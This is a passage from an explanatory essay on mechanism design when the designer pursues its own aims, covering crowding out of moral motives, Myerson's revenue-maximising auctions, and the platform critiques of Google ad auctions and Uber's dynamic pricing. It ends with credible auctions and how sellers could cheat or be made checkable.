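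Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) found a similar reaction to a minimum requirement. An agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to a principal, who received two points for each one given. The principal could impose a low minimum or leave the agent free to choose. When the minimum was 10 points, agents gave about 17.5 points on average if the principal imposed it and about 23 if the principal did not. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the requirement as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

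This result has proved less robust. *Hidden Costs of Control* describes three repetitions of the experiment with 364 students, whose behaviour largely conflicted with the original findings. Control still had hidden costs, but they were mostly small.

Bowles and Hwang argue that an incentive inevitably reveals something about the person offering it. Workers may learn from a bonus that the employer thinks they would otherwise slack off, that the job is unpleasant, or that the employer hopes to profit unfairly from them. So even if a designer can commit to its rules, its interests affect how people respond to them.

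The standard definition of a mechanism covers only actions and outcomes, so it cannot distinguish a trustee whose investor had waived a fine from one whose investor never had the option. Both faced the same monetary choices, yet the first returned a larger share. The revelation principle has a related problem, because its proof assumes that agents feel the same about an outcome whichever rules produce it. *Efficient incentives* (2024) shows that the principle can still hold when people are altruistic, or even spiteful, if their preferences are only about outcomes. But it fails in a 2016 model by Bierbrauer and Netzer, in which preferences also depend on the messages a mechanism lets people send.

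### The best subsidy when subsidies affect motives

Bowles and Hwang show that when incentives weaken moral motives, governments should use incentives less in some cases but not in others.

In their model, a planner pays a subsidy *s* for each unit that citizens contribute to a public good. Citizens also have a sense of duty, worth *v* per unit to them without a subsidy and *v* + λ*s* with one. Each dollar of subsidy therefore adds 1 + λ dollars to a citizen's total motivation. Separability means λ is zero. If λ is negative, the subsidy **crowds out** duty, and if λ is positive, the subsidy strengthens it.

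Suppose the planner wants a certain share of citizens to complete a first-aid course. For the citizen who is hardest to persuade among those the planner needs, the last hour of training costs $20 in effort. It brings her $2 in personal benefit and satisfies a sense of duty worth $12, so she is $6 short. A naive planner, who assumes separability, offers $6. If λ is -0.5, this takes $3 off her sense of duty, and she still does not finish the course. The subsidy that works is

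shortfall / (1 + λ) = $6 / 0.5 = $12.

With a $12 subsidy, her sense of duty falls to $6, and 2 + 12 + 6 makes the required $20. A planner who understands crowding out pays twice as much as one who does not. If λ is -1 or below, no subsidy can reach the target, so the planner should offer none. If λ were +0.5, a $4 subsidy would be enough.

When the planner maximises citizens' total welfare rather than aiming for a fixed target, crowding out can raise or lower the best subsidy. It makes each dollar of subsidy less effective, which favours spending less. But it also reduces contributions, and if the public good becomes scarce, each further contribution may be worth much more. In a simulation with 10,000 citizens and steeply diminishing returns, increasing crowding out by changing λ from 0 to -0.9 raised the best subsidy from 0.671 to 0.769, even though contributions fell from 0.215 to 0.024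 of the maximum. When every contribution was equally valuable, more crowding out lowered the best subsidy.

The model assumes that the planner is benevolent and that λ is the same whoever offers the subsidy. It therefore leaves out the designer's perceived motives, which the Bonn experiment suggests matter most. If people respond as the trustees in Bonn did, λ should be lower when they suspect the designer of greed. Such a designer would have to pay more for the same behaviour, or might be unable to buy it at all.

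### The evidence that incentives work

Bowles and Hwang write in their conclusion that "incentives work". They work especially well as rewards for things people had little other reason to do, and as penalties that do not reflect badly on whoever imposes them. Fehr and Rockenbach point to experiments in which punishing people who fail to contribute to a public good greatly increases cooperation. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have made parents arrive on time.

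All this counts against the idea that incentives usually backfire, but it does not establish separability, because an increase in contributions shows only that λ is above -1. In the first-aid example, the $6 subsidy moves people in the right direction, but the planner still misses the target. Researchers who checked only the direction would call the subsidy a success.

Comparing a large incentive with a small one can also mislead a designer, because the comparison may miss effort lost by introducing incentives at all. Bowles and Hwang describe an experiment by Irlenbusch and Sliwka in which workers responded to changes in a piece rate almost exactly as selfish workers would, yet worked harder when there was no piece rate. Gneezy and Rustichini similarly found that students paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an intelligence test did worse than students who hadn't been told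 about any payment for answers.

Designers can also try to strengthen moral motives directly. In experiments by Galbiati and Vertova, people contributed more when the obligation stated in the rules was higher, even though the financial reward for each extra unit stayed the same. Bowles and Hwang take this as support for the economist Albert Hirschman's view that a prohibition can discourage behaviour more than an equally costly charge, because people learn from it that the behaviour is wrong.

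*Incentives, Socialization, and Civic Preferences* (Hwang and Bowles, 2017) extends the analysis to the values that parents teach their children. Some people, called "Civics", always contribute to a public good, while others contribute only when it suits them. A subsidy makes it less costly to be a Civic, but it also makes contributing a weaker sign of good character. If half the population are Civics and nobody else contributes, every contributor is a Civic. If the subsidy brings in a fifth of the others, only 83% of contributors are Civics, and contributors earn less esteem. In this model the lower cost outweighs the loss of esteem, so the subsidy still encourages parents to raise Civics. But Civics never do better on average than other people, so upbringing alone cannot sustain them, and the planner also needs schools or other public institutions to teach civic values.

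A planner who can change people's preferences influences what citizens want as well as what they do. Boston Review's *The Moral Economy*, a review of Bowles's book of that name, objects that a lawmaker who manages people's motives wisely but gives them no part in ruling is closer to Plato's philosopher king than to Aristotle's legislator. Hwang and Bowles observe that religious orders, political parties, firms and states have all tried to change people's preferences. Their planner does so to encourage contributions to a public good, but a firm or a party could use similar methods to encourage loyalty to itself.

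## Designers who pursue their own objective

A firm that sets the rules can profit from people without changing what they want, by choosing different rules, which the theory will help it find. In the painting auction, the seller wanted the painting to go to the bidder who valued it more. In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) asked what a seller should do if he wants only money. He kept the private values, the requirement that honesty be an equilibrium and the bidders' right not to take part, and changed only what the seller maximises.

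### Virtual values

A seller faces a single buyer, whose value for the good is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. At a price of $60, he makes a sale 40% of the time. With 100 such buyers, cutting the price to $59 would bring him one more sale on average, worth $59, but the 40 buyers who would have paid $60 would each pay a dollar less, so he would gain $19. At a price of $40, cutting by a dollar would bring in $39 and cost him $60, so he would lose $21.

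A buyer's **virtual value** is what selling to that buyer adds to revenue after subtracting the discount that everyone with a higher value then gets. It equals

v - (1 - F(v)) / f(v),

where v is the buyer's value, F(v) is the probability that a value is v or lower, and f(v) measures how densely values cluster around v. If we count money in units of $100, so that values are uniform between 0 and 1, then F(v) is v, f(v) is 1, and the virtual value is 2v - 1. This is 0.2 for a buyer with a value of 0.6, and negative for any buyer with a value below 1/2. Bulow and Roberts (1989) later showed that it matches the marginal revenue of ordinary monopoly theory.

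The seller must give the discount because a bidder can pose as someone with a slightly lower value, as Ada could in the bilateral trade. Myerson proved that if a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to gain nothing, the seller's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner (counting zero when there is no sale). Expected revenue therefore depends only on who wins in each case, so first-price and second-price auctions bring in the same amount on average when the same bidder wins both.

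A seller with no use for the painting should give it to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keep it if every virtual value is negative. For Ada and Ben, whose values come from the same range, this means a second-price auction with a **reserve price** (the lowest price the seller will accept) of 1/2, or $50.

A designer who wants to maximise welfare follows the same procedure with v in place of 2v - 1, and so sets no reserve. A designer who gives equal weight to revenue and total welfare averages v and 2v - 1, and sets a reserve of 1/3. Honest bidding is Ada's best choice under all three designers.

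### What the reserve price costs

The reserve changes the result in two of the three cases below.

| Ada's and Ben's values | How often | Average price without a reserve | Average price with a reserve of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | no sale |
| One below, one above | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Without a reserve, total welfare averages 2/3, of which the seller gets 1/3 and the bidders together get 1/3. With the reserve, the seller's expected revenue rises by 1/12 to 5/12, but the painting goes unsold a quarter of the time, and total welfare falls by 1/12 to 7/12. The bidders bear both amounts, so their combined share falls from 1/3 to 1/6. In dollars, the seller gains $8.33 on average, and Ada and Ben together lose $16.67.

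The best reserve is the same for any number of bidders, but it matters less when there are more of them. With *n* bidders, the painting goes unsold with probability (1/2)ⁿ, which is less than one in a thousand with ten bidders.

A seller who knows more about the bidders can do better still. Suppose he knows that Ben's value is at most $60 and Ada's is at most $100. Their virtual values are then 2v - 60 and 2v - 100. If Ben's value is $50 and Ada's is $65, Ben wins, because his virtual value is $40 and hers is $30. Handicapping Ada discourages her from understating a high value.

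Myerson also gives an example in which the seller captures all the expected gains. Two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100, and they are more likely to have the same value than different ones. The seller charges 100 to a bidder who reports 100, and makes anyone who reports 10 accept a bet on the other's report. An honest bidder breaks even on this bet on average, while a bidder who lies loses money on average. The object always goes to a bidder who values it most, and the seller collects the object's full expected value of 70. The auction is therefore optimal by the standard measure of collective welfare, although neither bidder expects to gain from it.

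### The reply from competition

Sellers may make more money by attracting bidders than by restricting sales. Bulow and Klemperer (1996) proved in *Auctions Versus Negotiations* that, under certain conditions, a seller earns more with one extra bidder and no reserve price than with the best possible mechanism and the existing bidders.

| | Two bidders, no reserve | Two bidders, reserve of 1/2 | Three bidders, no reserve |
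|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| All bidders together | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Each bidder | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Total welfare | 2/3 | 7/12 | 3/4 |

Virtual values show why adding a third bidder raises the seller's revenue at least as much as setting the best reserve. With two bidders and the best reserve, the seller earns the average of the largest of three numbers: the two bidders' virtual values and zero. With three bidders and no reserve, the third bidder's virtual value replaces the zero. It also averages zero, but it varies, and because the seller earns the largest of the three, high values add more on average than low values take away.

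This reply answers the complaint about waste, because an auction without a reserve always ends in a sale. It does less for Ada, who expects 1/12 with either a reserve or a third bidder. The seller still has a reason to set a reserve when there are three bidders, since a reserve of 1/2 would raise his revenue from 1/2 to 17/32. It would also cut the bidders' combined share from 1/4 to 11/64.

The theorem also requires the extra bidder to be serious, meaning sure to value the object at least as much as the seller does. If the third bidder in this example had less than an even chance of being interested, the seller would do better with two bidders and a reserve. A seller of several identical items needs an extra bidder for each. The bidders must also have values drawn from the same range. Course notes from Brown University describe an auction in which one bidder's value is enormous and everyone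 else's is close to zero, so without a reserve the price will be close to zero, however many low-value bidders join.

The working paper *Does a Seller Really Want Another Bidder?* criticises Bulow and Klemperer for not modelling how the seller finds another bidder. If bidding is costly, people will enter only if they expect to gain enough, and a high reserve price may keep them away. This could restrain a greedy seller, provided bidders can take their money elsewhere.

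Competition among bidders does not restrain a designer who controls entry. In 1993 the board of Paramount agreed to sell the company to Viacom, although it knew that another firm, QVC, was interested. The deal gave Viacom options on 24 million Paramount shares and a $100 million fee if anyone else bought the company. The Delaware courts sided with QVC, and Bulow and Klemperer think the courts were right because an auction should have earned the shareholders more. Their model leaves out a board's wish to keep control of the company, which might make the board prefer one buyer to another.

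An online platform often sets the terms of entry. An advertiser who wants to reach people searching on Google has to buy from Google. On a platform that buys labour, an additional bidder is another worker, whose arrival lets the platform pay less.

### The case against the platforms

The best-developed critique of platforms as mechanism designers comes from Viljoen, Goldenfein and McGuigan (2021), in *Design choices*. Their argument rests on four premises:

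1. Mechanism design owes its standing to the promise that people who choose freely, using their own private information, can produce the greatest collective welfare.
2. The theory assumes a designer who lacks that information, whereas platforms collect enough data to infer much of it.
3. Platforms use what they learn to take a larger share of the value that participants create.
4. Platforms rely on the original promise to justify their control.

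They conclude that the justification fails for platforms, which imitate markets but work more like systems of management.

The promise of collective welfare applies to only part of the field. Myerson explicitly aimed to maximise a seller's revenue, and Viljoen and colleagues list revenue among a designer's possible goals. Viljoen and colleagues also offer little evidence that platforms rely on the promise. They quote Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, who called online advertising "a poster child for algorithmic mechanism design", but he was describing the technique rather than who benefits from it. The premises about information and surplus are easier to test.

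### Search advertising

Google sells the advertising slots beside its search results through a **generalised second-price (GSP) auction**. In its simplest form, the highest bidder gets the top slot, the next gets the slot below, and each pays the bid just below its own for every click. Google also adjusts the ranking for each advertisement's quality and its chance of attracting clicks.

Suppose three florists compete for two slots, one that brings 100 clicks a day and one that brings 80. A click is worth $10 to Iris, $6 to Jay and $2 to Kim. If all three bid honestly, Iris gets the top slot at $6 a click and gains $400 a day. She would do better to bid $5, which would get her the lower slot at $2 a click and a gain of $640 a day.

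Under VCG, Iris would pay $280 for the top slot, because without her Jay would get 20 more clicks worth $6 each and Kim would get 80 more worth $2 each. She would gain $720 by bidding honestly, compared with $640 in the lower slot.

Viljoen and colleagues point out that by choosing GSP, Google gave up VCG's guarantees of honest bids and an efficient result. In the florist example, if Iris bids $2.50 under GSP and the other two bid honestly, nobody can gain by changing a bid, yet Jay gets the top slot and the clicks are worth $80 less in total than they could be.

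But this does not show that Google chose GSP to take more from advertisers. In that bad equilibrium Google collects $410, less than the $440 it would collect under VCG. If Iris and Kim bid honestly and Jay bids $3.50, the bids are again in equilibrium, the slots go to the right florists, and Google collects $510. GSP can also reasonably be defended on the grounds that it is easier to explain than VCG and that it replaced first-price auctions, in which advertisers had spent money on software that constantly adjusted their bids. Facebook uses a version of VCG.

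Google's reserve prices are better evidence for the critique. Viljoen and colleagues cite a 2020 report by Fiona Scott Morton and David Dinielli, which found evidence that buyers in most Google search auctions pay the reserve. They think this suggests that Google has learned to set reserves between the highest and second-highest bids. That is possible, but a seller who knows no more than the seller in Myerson's model could produce the same pattern. In the auction with Ada and Ben, for example, the winner pays the reserve in two thirds of sales.

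The data matter more when the same people bid repeatedly. In a single second-price auction, Ada can safely reveal that the painting is worth $70 to her. If the seller will use her bid to set a reserve of $69 next time, she has a reason to bid less today. The series is then not strategy-proof, even if each auction is strategy-proof on its own and the seller never breaks an announced rule.

### Ride-hailing pay

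Platforms for drivers and couriers often influence workers through prices and information instead of orders, because giving orders could legally make them employers. Until 2023, Uber's drivers in Britain earned a fare based on time and distance, minus a fixed commission of 20% and later 25%. The fixed commission partly aligned Uber's interests with the drivers', because Uber could not charge a passenger more without paying the driver more. In February 2023, Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, in which an algorithm sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber's chief executive later told investors that the aim was to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

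A platform can gain from knowing its drivers better. Suppose, for example, a passenger will pay £20 for a trip, and the least a driver will accept is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £20. If the platform knows nothing more, its best offer is £10, which half the drivers refuse. Now suppose the platform can infer from past behaviour which £4 band each driver's minimum falls in, so it can make a different offer to each band.

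| Average per trip offered | Same offer to all drivers | Offers fitted to five bands |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's gain | £5.00 | £8.20 |
| Driver's gain | £2.50 | £1.70 |
| Total | £7.50 | £9.90 |

The better-informed platform wastes fewer trips, so total welfare, the measure most mechanism designers use, rises even though drivers as a group lose. Critics therefore need an argument about fairness or about drivers' control over their work, because total welfare favours the platform. Some drivers do not lose. Those who will not work for less than £10 get nothing from the uniform offer, but most of them get an acceptable offer when the platform can tell drivers apart.

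*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of what happened in practice. The Oxford-led team worked with Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, and 258 drivers who used their legal right to obtain their data from Uber. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The team found that average inflation-adjusted pay, counting the time drivers spent waiting for work, fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Without waiting time, which Uber does not pay for, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

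Uber says its share of fares has been stable for years, and its average cut per trip did remain 25%. But the median cut rose to 29%, and Uber took a larger percentage of higher fares. If it keeps 5% of a £10 fare and 45% of a £40 fare, its average cut per trip is 25%, but it keeps £18.50 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 37%.

Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on a trip rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. Dynamic pricing may not account for all of the rise, because the earlier period began in January 2020, when the commission was still 20%, and included most of the pandemic. The amount Uber kept is also not all profit, because Uber has to cover its costs from it.

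Drivers' pay also became harder to predict. The researchers trained statistical models on trips from one year and tested them on the next. Models trained on 2022 data failed completely on 2023 trips, but those trained on 2023 data predicted 2024 pay about as well as earlier models had before the change. So drivers may be able to learn the new system, though what they knew about the old one became much less useful.

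We cannot tell from the study how much of the fall in hourly pay was due to dynamic pricing, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time. Drivers who sign up with a campaigning organisation may also have more grievances than most. The evidence does not show that Uber estimates the lowest pay each driver will accept, as the platform in the example does. Pay that varies by trip could instead reflect local demand.

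Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but is mostly weaker. Gridwise (2026), a company that collects data from gig drivers, reports that American passengers paid 9.6% more in December 2025 than a year earlier. Platform fees per trip rose by 33.2%, while drivers' gross hourly pay rose by only 4.1%. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) found that Uber and Lyft quoted people very different prices for identical journeys. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026) reports gaps of up to 42.4%, along with Uber's response that market conditions can change between requests.

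Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that an international arm of Worker Info Exchange has sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. The group claims that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. The court has not yet tested that figure, and the group belongs to the same campaign that helped gather the Oxford data.

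Uber's strongest defence is that drivers see the pay for each trip and may refuse it. In mechanism design terms, every offer satisfies the participation constraint. But that constraint requires only that a trip be at least as good as the driver's alternative at that moment, which may be more unpaid waiting in a car already paid for. Uber can add drivers at little cost, and each new driver makes the alternative worse for the others. Some drivers in the Oxford study also suspected that refusing trips would bring them fewer offers.

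In France, industry agreements limit what the algorithm can offer by guaranteeing drivers at least €9 a trip and €30 for each hour of activity, including the drive to the passenger, according to Entrevue's *Uber : sur une course facturée 30 euros, combien reste réellement au chauffeur ?*. Drivers still pay for their own cars and fuel. A report by Worker Info Exchange and the European Trade Union Confederation found that Uber's cut reached 45% on some French trips. Uber replied that most of the fare goes to drivers.

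The evidence supports the claim that Uber has kept more of what passengers pay, and shows that separate pricing lets it do so. In search advertising, the case against Google's reserve prices is plausible but less complete. Neither case establishes that platforms owe their power to the prestige of economic theory, since Google's position in search and Uber's supply of waiting drivers would give them much of that power anyway.

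### The dispute over the 1994 spectrum auctions

Viljoen and colleagues think that mechanism design served private interests long before platforms adopted it. They cite the historians of economics Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah on the US government's auctions of radio spectrum licences, which began in 1994. Mirowski and Nik-Khah argue that telecommunications companies lobbied for designs that would favour them, while experimental economists turned game theory into a working system. In the usual account, the government chose the format based on game theory.

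The theorists who helped design the auctions give more credit to the theory. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, two of the main architects, proposed selling many licences at the same time over repeated rounds. A licence for one region may be worth more to a company that also wins the region next door, so bidders needed to be able to watch prices develop and change their plans. Milgrom and Wilson made the proposal while working for a telephone company, Pacific Bell, and the designers have not hidden that bidders employed several of them.

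The two accounts agree on much of what happened but differ on why the government accepted the advice. Lobbying shows that companies expected to gain from a particular format, but a company may also pay for a good argument that suits its interests. If the government accepted a bad argument, the episode would be closer to capture, in which an overseer's decisions come to favor those it oversees.

By Myerson's reasoning, a government that wanted only revenue would have handicapped the strongest bidders, as the seller handicapped Ada, so those bidders had good reason to lobby for equal treatment. But a government that wanted the licences to go to whoever valued them most would also have treated bidders equally, so the format alone does not show whether lobbying influenced it.

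## Designers who can break their own rules

Myerson's seller chooses rules that favour him and then follows them, even when he could make more money by cheating. Suppose Ada bids $100 in a second-price auction, and the seller tells her that she has won and owes $99. That price is correct if Ben, the next-highest bidder, bid $99, but if he bid $60, the seller has overcharged her by $39. Ada never saw Ben's bid, so she cannot tell which he bid.

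In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly customer his full postal bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. They also cite a trade newsletter's report that companies running online advertising auctions raise the minimum price after the bids arrive. Christie's and Sotheby's can legally call out invented bids, known as chandelier bids, to make demand look stronger.

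### What a designer can get away with

Akbarpour and Li imagine an auctioneer who telephones the bidders one at a time. A bidder knows what the auctioneer asked her, what she replied, whether she won and what she paid, but nothing about the other calls. A **safe deviation** is a departure from the announced rules that no participant can detect, because each one sees exactly what the rules would have produced for some possible types of the other participants. A mechanism is **credible** if no safe deviation would make the designer better off than following the rules.

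The innocent explanations do not have to agree with each other. Suppose a broker passes a seller's price on to a buyer and takes a 10% commission. If the seller asks for $200 and the broker tells the buyer $230, the buyer thinks the seller asked for $230, the seller thinks the buyer paid $200, and the broker keeps the extra $30. The buyer and seller could catch him by comparing the prices they were told, but the definition assumes that they don't.

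Akbarpour and Li took the idea from Hurwicz. In his 1972 paper, a participant cheats by acting as an honest person with different preferences would. Akbarpour and Li's auctioneer cheats by misrepresenting other people's preferences instead of his own.

### Two properties out of three

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder acts once, without knowing what the others have done, which makes the auction quick and cheap to run. In a strategy-proof auction, bidders don't have to guess what their rivals will do, and in a credible one they don't have to trust the seller. Akbarpour and Li proved that no auction can be all three if it also maximises the seller's revenue and only the winner pays. They assume that the bidders' values are independent and come from the same range, and that a higher value always means a higher virtual value.

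Earlier theorists had shown that, under these assumptions, the second-price auction with a reserve price is the only sealed-bid, strategy-proof auction that maximises revenue. That auction is not credible, because the seller can exaggerate the second-highest bid, so the impossibility follows.

If the seller gives up strategy-proofness, he is left with the first-price auction. Suppose Ada's bid of $40 in a sealed-bid auction sometimes wins at a price of $15 and sometimes at $30, depending on Ben's bid. Whenever she should pay $15, the seller can charge her $30, and she can't tell that he cheated because she might have owed that much. The auction can be credible only if her price doesn't depend on other bids. In a first-price auction, she would notice any price above her bid, and selling to a lower bidder would bring in less, so the seller gains nothing by cheating.

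If he gives up sealed bids instead, he can hold an ascending auction. He could then try to push up the price by pretending that Ben is still bidding. Suppose the two bidders' values are again equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the reserve is $50, and Ben drops out at $60. Under the rules, Ada gets the painting for $60. The seller knows only that her value is between $60 and $100. If he fakes bids until the price reaches $70, there is a one in four chance that she drops out too and he sells nothing. He would earn $52.50 on average instead of a certain $60, and even less if he pushed the price higher.

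The general proof uses the fact that Ada should stay in until the price reaches her value, whatever the seller secretly does. If some secret departure from the rules raised his revenue, he could announce it as the rule and the bidders would behave the same way. The new auction would then earn more than the original, which is impossible because the original already earned the most possible.

This argument works only if the reserve price is already the most profitable one. Suppose the seller has promised to set no reserve, and Ben drops out at $20. Ada's value now lies between $20 and $100. If the seller fakes bids up to $50, he has a five in eight chance of selling at that price, so he earns $31.25 on average, compared with $20 if he is honest. A seller who wants money therefore cannot credibly run an ascending auction without a reserve, even though that auction always gives the painting to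 the bidder who values it most. He can credibly run a first-price auction without a reserve, which achieves the same welfare, but then the bidders have to guess how far below their values to bid.

Akbarpour and Li do not say which property to give up. Some internet advertising auctions must finish within milliseconds, leaving no time for several rounds. Strategy-proofness matters more when bidders are inexperienced, and credibility matters most when bidders do not know who their rivals are or want to keep their own bids private.

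### Why honest reports become dangerous

The revelation principle, which replaces any mechanism with one that collects honest reports, depends on the designer being committed to the rules. If we apply it to the ascending auction, we get the second-price auction. The two give the same result when the seller follows the rules. But if Ada's value is $90 and Ben's is $60, the seller in the ascending auction learns only that Ada's is above $60. In the second-price auction, he learns that it is exactly $90, which he can use only to overcharge her.

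A theorist who considers only mechanisms that collect reports will therefore overlook the ascending auction, the only format that is both strategy-proof and credible under Akbarpour and Li's conditions. Akbarpour and Li also proved that in every credible auction, a bidder who might win without hearing from the seller again must already know what she will pay. If Ada's price depends on Ben's value, she has to learn something about his value during the auction.

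Sequential bidding also lets a seller keep a promise he would otherwise want to break. Under the handicap in the previous section, Ada needed a value of at least $70 to beat Ben's $50. In a first-price auction, a seller who promised this handicap would break the promise whenever Ada bid more than Ben. In an ascending auction, he can ask Ada for $70 when he asks Ben for $50, and $71 when he asks Ben for $51. If Ada drops out at $65, he has learned only that she will not go further, and he does best to keep to the handicap.

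Credibility also rules out the scheme in which the seller captured all the expected gains by making a low bidder bet on the other bidder's report, because if only the seller sees both reports, the seller can always announce that the bidder has lost the bet.

### When the seller's own cost is private

The first-price auction is credible in Akbarpour and Li's model partly because every bidder knows what the reserve price should be. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) study the case where that price depends on something only the seller knows, such as how much a family would mind leaving its house.

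Here is their main example, with the amounts multiplied by 30 to give whole dollars. Ada and Ben each value a painting at either $30 or $60, with equal probability. Parting with it costs the seller either nothing or $21, and only he knows which. The most profitable first-price auction has different rules in the two cases:

| Seller's cost | Reserve price | Bids allowed |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30 | $30 or $50 |
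| $21 | $60 | $60, or no bid |

When the reserve is $30, a bidder with a value of $60 has no reason to bid as if her value were $30. If she bids $50, she wins three times in four and gains $10 each time, and if she bids $30, she wins one time in four and gains $30, so either bid earns her $7.50 on average.

Suppose the seller's cost is zero. He calls Ada first and tells her that the reserve is $30, and she bids $50. If he follows the rules when he calls Ben, he earns $50 whatever Ben does. But he can tell Ben that the reserve is $60. Half the time Ben agrees to pay $60, and otherwise the seller takes Ada's $50, so he earns $55 on average. If Ada loses, she assumes that Ben also bid $50 and won the tie. Ben assumes that the seller has a high cost.

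Bidders who understand this will expect it. Ada will bid less because she knows the seller will use her bid against Ben, and the seller will earn less than if he had been unable to cheat. In this small example, he can avoid the problem by setting a reserve of $60 whatever his cost, since this earns him just as much on average. But if values and costs can fall anywhere within a range, the best reserve depends on the cost. Banchio and colleagues proved that no sealed-bid auction can then be both credible and as profitable as possible.

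In that setting, the seller in the optimal first-price auction always has a profitable way to cheat. If an early bidder bids high, the seller raises the reserve for the next one. If all the earlier bidders decline, the seller lowers the reserve for the last bidder, who doesn't know he is last and thinks the seller has low costs. This second trick can also undermine a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it.

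The ascending auction is still credible. If Ada is waiting at $50, the seller does better to follow the rules, asking Ben whether he will beat $50 and then letting the two compete, than to gamble on quoting Ben a much higher price.

*Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) assumes that the seller can also ask for more money after the bidding. In the first-price auction, Ada's bid of $20 reveals her limit of $40. If the seller comes back and asks for $39, perhaps under another name, she will pay it, because she is still better off with the painting. Her bid was in effect a promise to pay no more than $20, and the seller had no reason to believe it. By this test, a first-price auction with two or more bidders is credible but not "very credible".

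Sornwanee developed this test with digital platforms in mind, because they may collect information about people long before anyone sets a price. The preprint's proof covers only one buyer. If the seller can choose any price after hearing from her, he will ask for $50 whatever she tells him. Sornwanee does not offer an auction for two or more bidders that passes the test.

### Sellers in the laboratory

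All these results assume that a seller will cheat whenever cheating is safe and profitable. Dianat and Freer (2023), in *Credibility in second-price auctions*, ran an experiment in which sellers could cheat. They recruited 285 subjects at the University of East Anglia and put them in groups of two buyers and one seller for ten rounds of bidding. The groups were anonymous and changed every round, so sellers could not build a reputation. Each buyer privately learned what the item was worth to them, between 0 and 100 tokens. Twenty tokens were worth £1.

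The researchers compared three auctions in which the seller received the revenue. A computer applied the rules in two of them. In the third, 48 sellers could choose the winner themselves and charge any price up to the winner's bid. The instructions to both sellers and buyers said that the highest bidder should win and pay the second-highest bid. Selfish sellers would charge the full winning bid instead, and buyers who expected this would bid half their value, as in a first-price auction.

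| Auction | Predicted bid, as share of value | Actual bid, as share of value | Average price, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.50 | 0.74 | 50 |
| Second-price, seller could overcharge | 0.50 | 0.83 | 53 |
| Second-price, computer applied the rules | 1.00 | 1.01 | 36 |

The theory predicts an average price of 33 tokens in all three. Buyers bid too much even in the first-price auction, where nobody could cheat, so the first-price result of 0.74 is a better benchmark for the 0.83 than the theoretical 0.50. The buyers seem to have expected sellers to overcharge, but by less than they could have.

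Sellers gave the item to the highest bidder 99% of the time, which suggests that they understood the game. On average, they overcharged by 60% of the gap between the two bids. Three sellers never overcharged, 22 sometimes did and 23 always did, but only six took the whole gap every time. Each extra 10 tokens in the gap raised the chance of overcharging by four percentage points.

Dianat and Freer suggest that people dislike breaking rules. In their model, a seller loses a fixed amount of utility for breaking the rule at all and a further amount that grows with the overcharge. This explains why sellers often left small gains alone and took only part of larger ones. But sellers might also have held back out of kindness to the buyers.

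To separate the two explanations, the researchers recruited 72 more subjects for a "no-rules" version. Sellers had the same choices, but the instructions never mentioned that the winner should pay the second-highest bid. Buyers bid 0.75 of their value, almost the same as in the first-price auction. Sellers took 27 percentage points more of the gap than before and were 14 points more likely to overcharge. Kindness alone would have restrained sellers equally in both versions, since everyone's possible earnings were the same. The announced rule itself therefore restrained sellers somewhat, although nobody enforced it.

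The sellers still broke the rule most of the time, and a seller could gain at most £5 a round by cheating. They also had to decide each time whether to overcharge a particular person. A company that programs its pricing once and applies it to millions of sales may be less reluctant, and it has much more to gain.

### Making cheating detectable

A designer can regain credibility by letting participants see more. In Banchio and colleagues' example, the seller can cheat only because Ada and Ben hear different reserve prices. If he has to announce one reserve price publicly before the bidding, the optimal first-price auction becomes credible again. He might still make a secret deal with one bidder before the announcement, but Banchio and colleagues show that the ascending auction also withstands such deals.

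Dianat and Freer suggest requiring sellers to publish the two highest bids. With two bidders, this would expose the seller who charged Ada $99, because Ben would know that he had bid $60. With three or more, it might not, because each loser could assume that another loser had bid $99. To detect the lie, the losers would have to tell each other their bids. Akbarpour and Li proved that a credible mechanism stays credible when participants share information in larger groups, and that a non-credible one may become credible. But bidders who share information can also conspire to keep the price low, which is one reason auctioneers conceal who has won.

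School admissions authorities can make their decisions easier to check without revealing anyone's application. Dianat and Freer point to work by Rustamdjan Hakimov and Madhav Raghavan, who propose publishing the lowest priority score each school accepted. An applicant who scored higher than that at a school and did not get a place she wanted there would know something had gone wrong.

A cryptographic **commitment** works like a sealed envelope for a bid. (This is narrower than the designer's commitment to its rules, although it can support that commitment.) Each bidder posts a coded version of their bid on a public board. Nobody can read the bid from the code, and the bidder cannot later claim to have made a different one. When bidding closes, the bidders reveal their bids, and anyone can check them against the codes and work out the correct price. The seller can no longer see Ada's bid of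 $100 and then invent a rival bid of $99.

The seller might still post fake bids of $70, $80 and $90 in advance and reveal only the most profitable one. The rules can discourage this by making bidders forfeit a large deposit for any bid they fail to reveal. A single fake bid that the seller has to reveal works like a reserve price, so he gains nothing from it if his official reserve is already the most profitable one. This scheme does not contradict the trilemma, because it needs a public board and a second step, and the model of private telephone calls has neither.

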